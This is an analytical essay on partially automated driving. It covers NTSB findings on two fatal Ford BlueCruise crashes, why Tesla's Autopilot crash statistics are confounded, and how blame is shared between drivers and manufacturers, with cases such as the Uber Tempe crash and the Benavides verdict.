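Ford's cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Both cars were going faster than that, so automatic emergency braking was the last protection. Drivers can switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise is running, but neither driver had.

In Philadelphia, the car detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, from 15 m away. It gave the detection a confidence of 0 out of 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. The camera had identified no threat, so the detection probably came from radar alone. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

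Less is known about the San Antonio crash because the module that should have stored the sensor readings saved nothing. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, although the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards.

NTSB concludes that both situations were probably beyond what Ford's collision-avoidance systems could handle. When Ford built these cars, the main American and European test programmes checked braking for a stationary car only at speeds up to about 50 mph. From September 2029, an American rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and to at least start braking at speeds up to 90 mph. NTSB calculates that if a car travelling at 74 mph started braking at the last point where it could have stopped in time from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. In one study of rear-end crashes, the risk of serious or fatal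 injury was about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph.

### Causes, recommendations and Ford's reply

In both cases, NTSB gives the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and links it to overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio, NTSB also cites the system's inability to detect the Honda and respond, and the Honda's position. The Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes intoxication. In Philadelphia, NTSB also cites the driver's speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise properly to the car's speed-limit assistance, which can hold the car to within 20 mph of the limit. BlueCruise works without that assistance.

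The evidence of overreliance is stronger in the San Antonio crash than in the Philadelphia one. The San Antonio driver was apparently sober, knew the system and had already received two alerts to look at the road. The Philadelphia driver might have crashed without any automation, given how much she had drunk, and the NTSB never interviewed her.

NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. It made six new recommendations:

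- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can handle.
- NHTSA should require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes, to record what the automation was doing, and to have driver monitoring that detects repeated short glances away and phones held in the line of sight. These are three separate recommendations.
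- Ford should improve its monitoring in the same way. It should also keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and limit speeding more tightly. These are two recommendations.

The recommendations to NHTSA and Ford cover only new vehicles, so even full compliance would not change cars already on the road. NTSB has asked for better crash data since 2017. NHTSA had planned to consider adding automation data to crash recorders, but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union requires new cars to record what their safety systems were doing before a crash.

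In *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores quotes Ford's reply that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford also promised to consider the recommendations seriously. Its reply doesn't address the main criticism, which is about the design. A timer that resets after a 0.2-second glance worked as Ford's engineers intended, and the San Antonio driver's last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds.

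The NTSB had seen similar failures in Tesla's Autopilot. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, the board's chair, Homendy, lists crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Culver City and Mountain View, California, in 2018, and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, and says overreliance played a role in all of them. The Williston crash was the first fatal U.S. crash involving partial automation. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In Mountain View, the driver was playing a game on his phone.

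### Does supervised automation lower crash rates?

These investigations show how supervision can fail, but not whether it fails more often than ordinary driving, because the NTSB doesn't investigate trips on which a car brakes for something its driver missed.

Tesla's published crash averages aren't enough to show that Autopilot makes driving safer, because people tend to use the automation on easier roads. Its *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2025 gives one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, and one per 702,000 miles for American cars in general. In 2026, US senators asked Tesla to prove its safety claims. Tesla is well placed to do so, because its cars send it data about where they drive and when the automation is on.

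Suppose that every car has 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 3 in cities, and that the automation has no effect at all. Drivers do 90 percent of their automated miles on motorways but only 40 percent of their manual miles. The crash rates per million miles are then

automated: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

manual: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2

The automated crash rate is 45 percent lower, even though the automation prevented no crashes. Statisticians call this confounding, because the type of road affects both how often people use the automation and how often they crash. Comparing automated and manual crash rates separately for motorways and cities removes the false benefit.

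Confounding can even make harmful automation look safer than manual driving. If the automation raised the crash rate by 50 percent on both kinds of road, its average would be 1.8, still 18 percent below the manual rate. The two averages would match only if the automation raised the crash rate on each kind of road by 83 percent.

In this example, city roads are only three times as dangerous as motorways, so road type alone could not make automated driving look more than three times as safe. Tesla reports a more than sixfold difference, which road type therefore cannot fully explain. Drivers may switch Autopilot off in heavy rain, at confusing junctions or before doing something difficult. Older and younger drivers may use it to different extents. Autopilot may also prevent some crashes.

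Noah Goodall (2023) tried to separate these effects in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*. Tesla's earlier figures implied 43 percent fewer crashes with Autopilot. After he adjusted for road type, the reduction fell to 10 percent, and after he also adjusted for drivers' ages, the crash rate was 11 percent higher with Autopilot. These results are good evidence that the raw comparison can't be trusted, but only weak evidence that Autopilot causes crashes, because he had to estimate who drove where.

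The comparison with American cars in general has other problems. Tesla counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while national statistics rely largely on police reports, which include many milder crashes. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and most have automatic emergency braking.

### What independent studies found

In a 2024 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared cars that had a Level 2 system with similar cars that had crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking, but no Level 2 system. The study covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. According to the NTSB, IIHS found no lower crash rate for the Level 2 cars after controlling for factors such as headlight quality. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, looked at insurance claims for the same Nissan model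 and found no clear extra benefit from the Level 2 system either.

This method counts every mile a car travels, not just the easy ones, but it can miss a real effect. Suppose drivers in the example above use the automation for 20 percent of all their miles, always on motorways, and it halves the crash rate there. It then prevents 0.1 of the 2.2 crashes per million miles, or less than 5 percent. A study could easily miss a decrease or increase that small. The cars were also early models, so the results may not apply to systems that now drive through cities.

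Homendy concludes that Level 2 systems are mainly convenience features and contrasts them with emergency braking. IIHS found that rear-end crashes fell by 50 percent in cars that combined emergency braking with a collision warning. Homendy uses the adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but avoids the lane centring because she knows she would get distracted. At the hearing, according to WDBO, she showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed.

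Her view fits the public evidence better than Tesla's claims do. But the institutes' failure to find a benefit doesn't prove that there is none, and a system introduced in 2026 could be safer than a 2017 Nissan. The manufacturer should have to show that its system is safer, since it has the data and is making the claim.

### What a fair comparison needs

Federal crash reports can't settle the question. Manufacturers must report serious crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. The NTSB counts 2,439 reports from Tesla between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total, and 35 from Ford.

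This doesn't make Teslas 70 times as dangerous as Fords, because Tesla learns of most of its crashes automatically from the cars. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post in an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB called. The reports also leave out how many miles people drove with each system, so nobody can calculate crash rates from them.

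A fair comparison would need:

- miles driven with the automation on and off, broken down by road type, speed, weather, light and traffic
- every crash above a fixed severity, detected in the same way in both groups
- the state of the automation for at least 30 seconds before each crash, including who or what switched it off
- the driver's age and experience, and ideally the same drivers with and without the automation
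- manual driving in cars of the same model and age, with the same emergency braking
- injuries to people outside the car.

The third item matters because a driver may grab the wheel two seconds before a crash that the controller caused. Counting that crash as manual would make the automation look safer than it is. Counting every crash within 30 seconds of automated driving would make it look less safe than it is, because some of those drivers took over calmly and then made their own mistake. With a detailed record, investigators could tell these cases apart.

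An experiment would be better still. A manufacturer could offer a new feature to a randomly chosen half of the owners who want it, make the rest wait six months, and compare all the crashes in each group. Road type, weather and age would be similar in the two groups on average. A company with millions of connected cars could do this through an ordinary software update, though it would have to enrol enough drivers to detect a small effect.

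### The driver accepted the duty

Even if Level 2 cars crashed less often than other cars, somebody might still be to blame for a particular crash, such as the one that killed the Honda driver in San Antonio.

One answer is that the supervisor is responsible. He switched on a system whose manual tells him to keep his eyes on the road at all times. He holds a licence, nobody made him use the automation, and he was the only person who could have braked. If the law excused drivers who stopped watching, people would have less reason to watch, and the victims would be strangers who had not agreed to the risk.

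This argument is strong against the Philadelphia driver, because she chose to drive after drinking and her car was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Automation doesn't cause an attentive person to make either choice. According to WDBO, prosecutors have charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending at the end of March 2026. Members of the board worried that drunk drivers seem to believe the automation will help them get home, which gives manufacturers a reason to act but doesn't excuse the driver.

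It is weaker against the San Antonio driver, although two alerts in half a minute should have made him stop using the navigation. He could accept the duty to supervise only as Ford had described it. In the owner's manual, Ford told drivers to watch the road but did not warn them that the cruise control would ignore stationary cars above 65 mph. The monitoring system also gave no alert in the last five seconds before the crash, when he looked at the road for only one second.

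### The moral crumple zone

The other answer begins with what people can reasonably do. If a hospital makes a nurse work for 30 hours and she misreads a dose, she has made the mistake, but the hospital created conditions that made a mistake likely. Decades of research on attention suggest that supervising a reliable controller also makes mistakes likely.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a "moral crumple zone" as a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had only limited control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

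Her argument excuses an operator only to the extent that the failure was predictable and the operator had little real chance to prevent it. One way to judge this is to ask what other people would have done in the same position. In the Volvo test-track study, 28 percent of drivers hit an obstacle after half an hour of supervising, even though they had known they might have to intervene. With a failure rate that high, calling each driver careless explains very little.

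As defenders of the driver's duty can point out, 72 percent of drivers avoided the obstacle, so the task was possible and there is good reason to expect drivers to try. This doesn't excuse a manufacturer for relying on them to succeed, because a company that sells a million cars can be sure that many of its customers will fail.

### Meaningful human control as a standard

Both sides can agree that somebody should answer for a crash, and the standard of meaningful human control makes that demand more precise. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them. The second, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their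 moral responsibility for its effects.

The tracking condition applies to the driver and controller together. In San Antonio, the man sitting in a stopped Honda ahead was a good reason to brake. Ford designed its cruise control to respond to a different reason, the danger of braking for a bridge or a sign at high speed. That would have been acceptable if the driver had reliably responded to stopped cars himself. He didn't, and the monitoring system couldn't detect that, so neither the driver nor the controller responded to the man in the Honda.

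Under the tracing condition, it is hard to blame only the driver. He knew he was responsible and apparently understood BlueCruise in general, but the 65 mph limit wasn't in the manual. Ford's engineers knew about the limit and knew that a 0.2-second glance would reset the timer. The crash therefore traces to the driver's decision to keep reading the screen and to the decisions of the people who approved those two settings.

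The tracing condition is also a useful check on the moral crumple zone argument, because blaming "the system" or "the company" can leave nobody answerable. A company that takes tracing seriously has to name the person who decided that five seconds without a warning was acceptable, and record their reasons.

As a standard, meaningful human control doesn't define how much attention is enough or how to divide damages between a driver and a manufacturer. A car could also meet the tracing condition and still be dangerous if a well-informed engineer openly accepted too much risk. The standard is most useful for checking a car's design before a crash, when the company can still change it.

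### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before impact.

NTSB's 2019 investigation found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. It wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but didn't act for another second, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Some months earlier, it had reduced the crew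 of its test cars from two people to one.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its drivers badly and doing too little about complacency. A prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, and only Vasquez faced criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

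There is more reason to hold Uber's safety driver responsible than most drivers, because watching the road was her paid job, she had trained for it, and Uber prohibited phones. But her case is also one of the clearest examples of a moral crumple zone. Other people had chosen the one-second delay, disabled the backup braking and removed the colleague who might have told her to look up. Her guilt doesn't reduce theirs, and because only she was prosecuted, no one was held responsible for most of those decisions.

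Meaningful human control supports blaming both. The software failed the tracking condition because it couldn't respond properly to a person crossing the road away from a junction. Tracing leads to Vasquez and to the engineers and managers, who knew more about the car's weaknesses than she did.

### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went straight through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

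Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, much as pressing the accelerator did in the 2026 Texas crash. Tesla also said no car of that time could have prevented the collision. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had let Autopilot run on a road it wasn't designed for, monitored McGee poorly and encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much.

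In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, though an appeals court could still change the result.

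The jury accepted part of each view. It assigned the driver, McGee, twice as much fault as Tesla, which fits the duty he had accepted. But it still held Tesla partly responsible, because his mistake was foreseeable as well as obvious. Punitive damages punish conduct rather than divide up the loss, so they were added to Tesla's 33 percent share. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, even though the jury found McGee mainly at fault.

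The verdict is weak evidence about how safe Autopilot is. Jurors considered one crash, lawyers chose the experts, and another jury might have divided the fault differently. The verdict does show that a manufacturer can't count on "the driver must supervise" to protect it in court. A driver can be mostly at fault without being the only one at fault, which matters to manufacturers because they can change a design for every customer at once.

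### The Level 2 loophole

A person behind the wheel can have much the same job in Uber's test car as in a customer's car that drives itself through a city, but the law may treat the two cars very differently. Koopman calls this the Level 2 loophole. Because many state laws apply only from Level 3 up and the manufacturer declares the level, a company can develop software that it hopes will one day need no driver, call it Level 2 for now, and avoid the rules for testing automated vehicles.

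California requires companies that test cars at Level 3 or above to obtain a permit, train their safety drivers and report collisions. Tesla told the state that Full Self-Driving was a Level 2 system, so those rules didn't cover the customers trying out early versions on public streets.

The label also shifts responsibility to the customer. Vasquez's employer had trained her, and investigators could question it about its safety practices. A customer with test software has no employer, may have had no training, and has agreed to be responsible for whatever the car does. If the company's next update makes the car worse at left turns, the customer may not discover this until the car is making one.

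Manufacturers can fairly answer that the label is correct, because a car that needs constant supervision is Level 2 under SAE's definitions. A higher label could encourage people to stop watching. If the test rules applied to every Level 2 car, they would also cover millions of ordinary cars whose automation only keeps them in their lane on a motorway.

Legislators could close much of the loophole without changing the levels. They could apply the testing rules to any car that turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights by itself, unless the manufacturer has shown that ordinary customers can supervise it safely. The line would be somewhat arbitrary, and companies would design products to fall just outside it. But manufacturers would have to show that customers can supervise the car before making them responsible for doing so.
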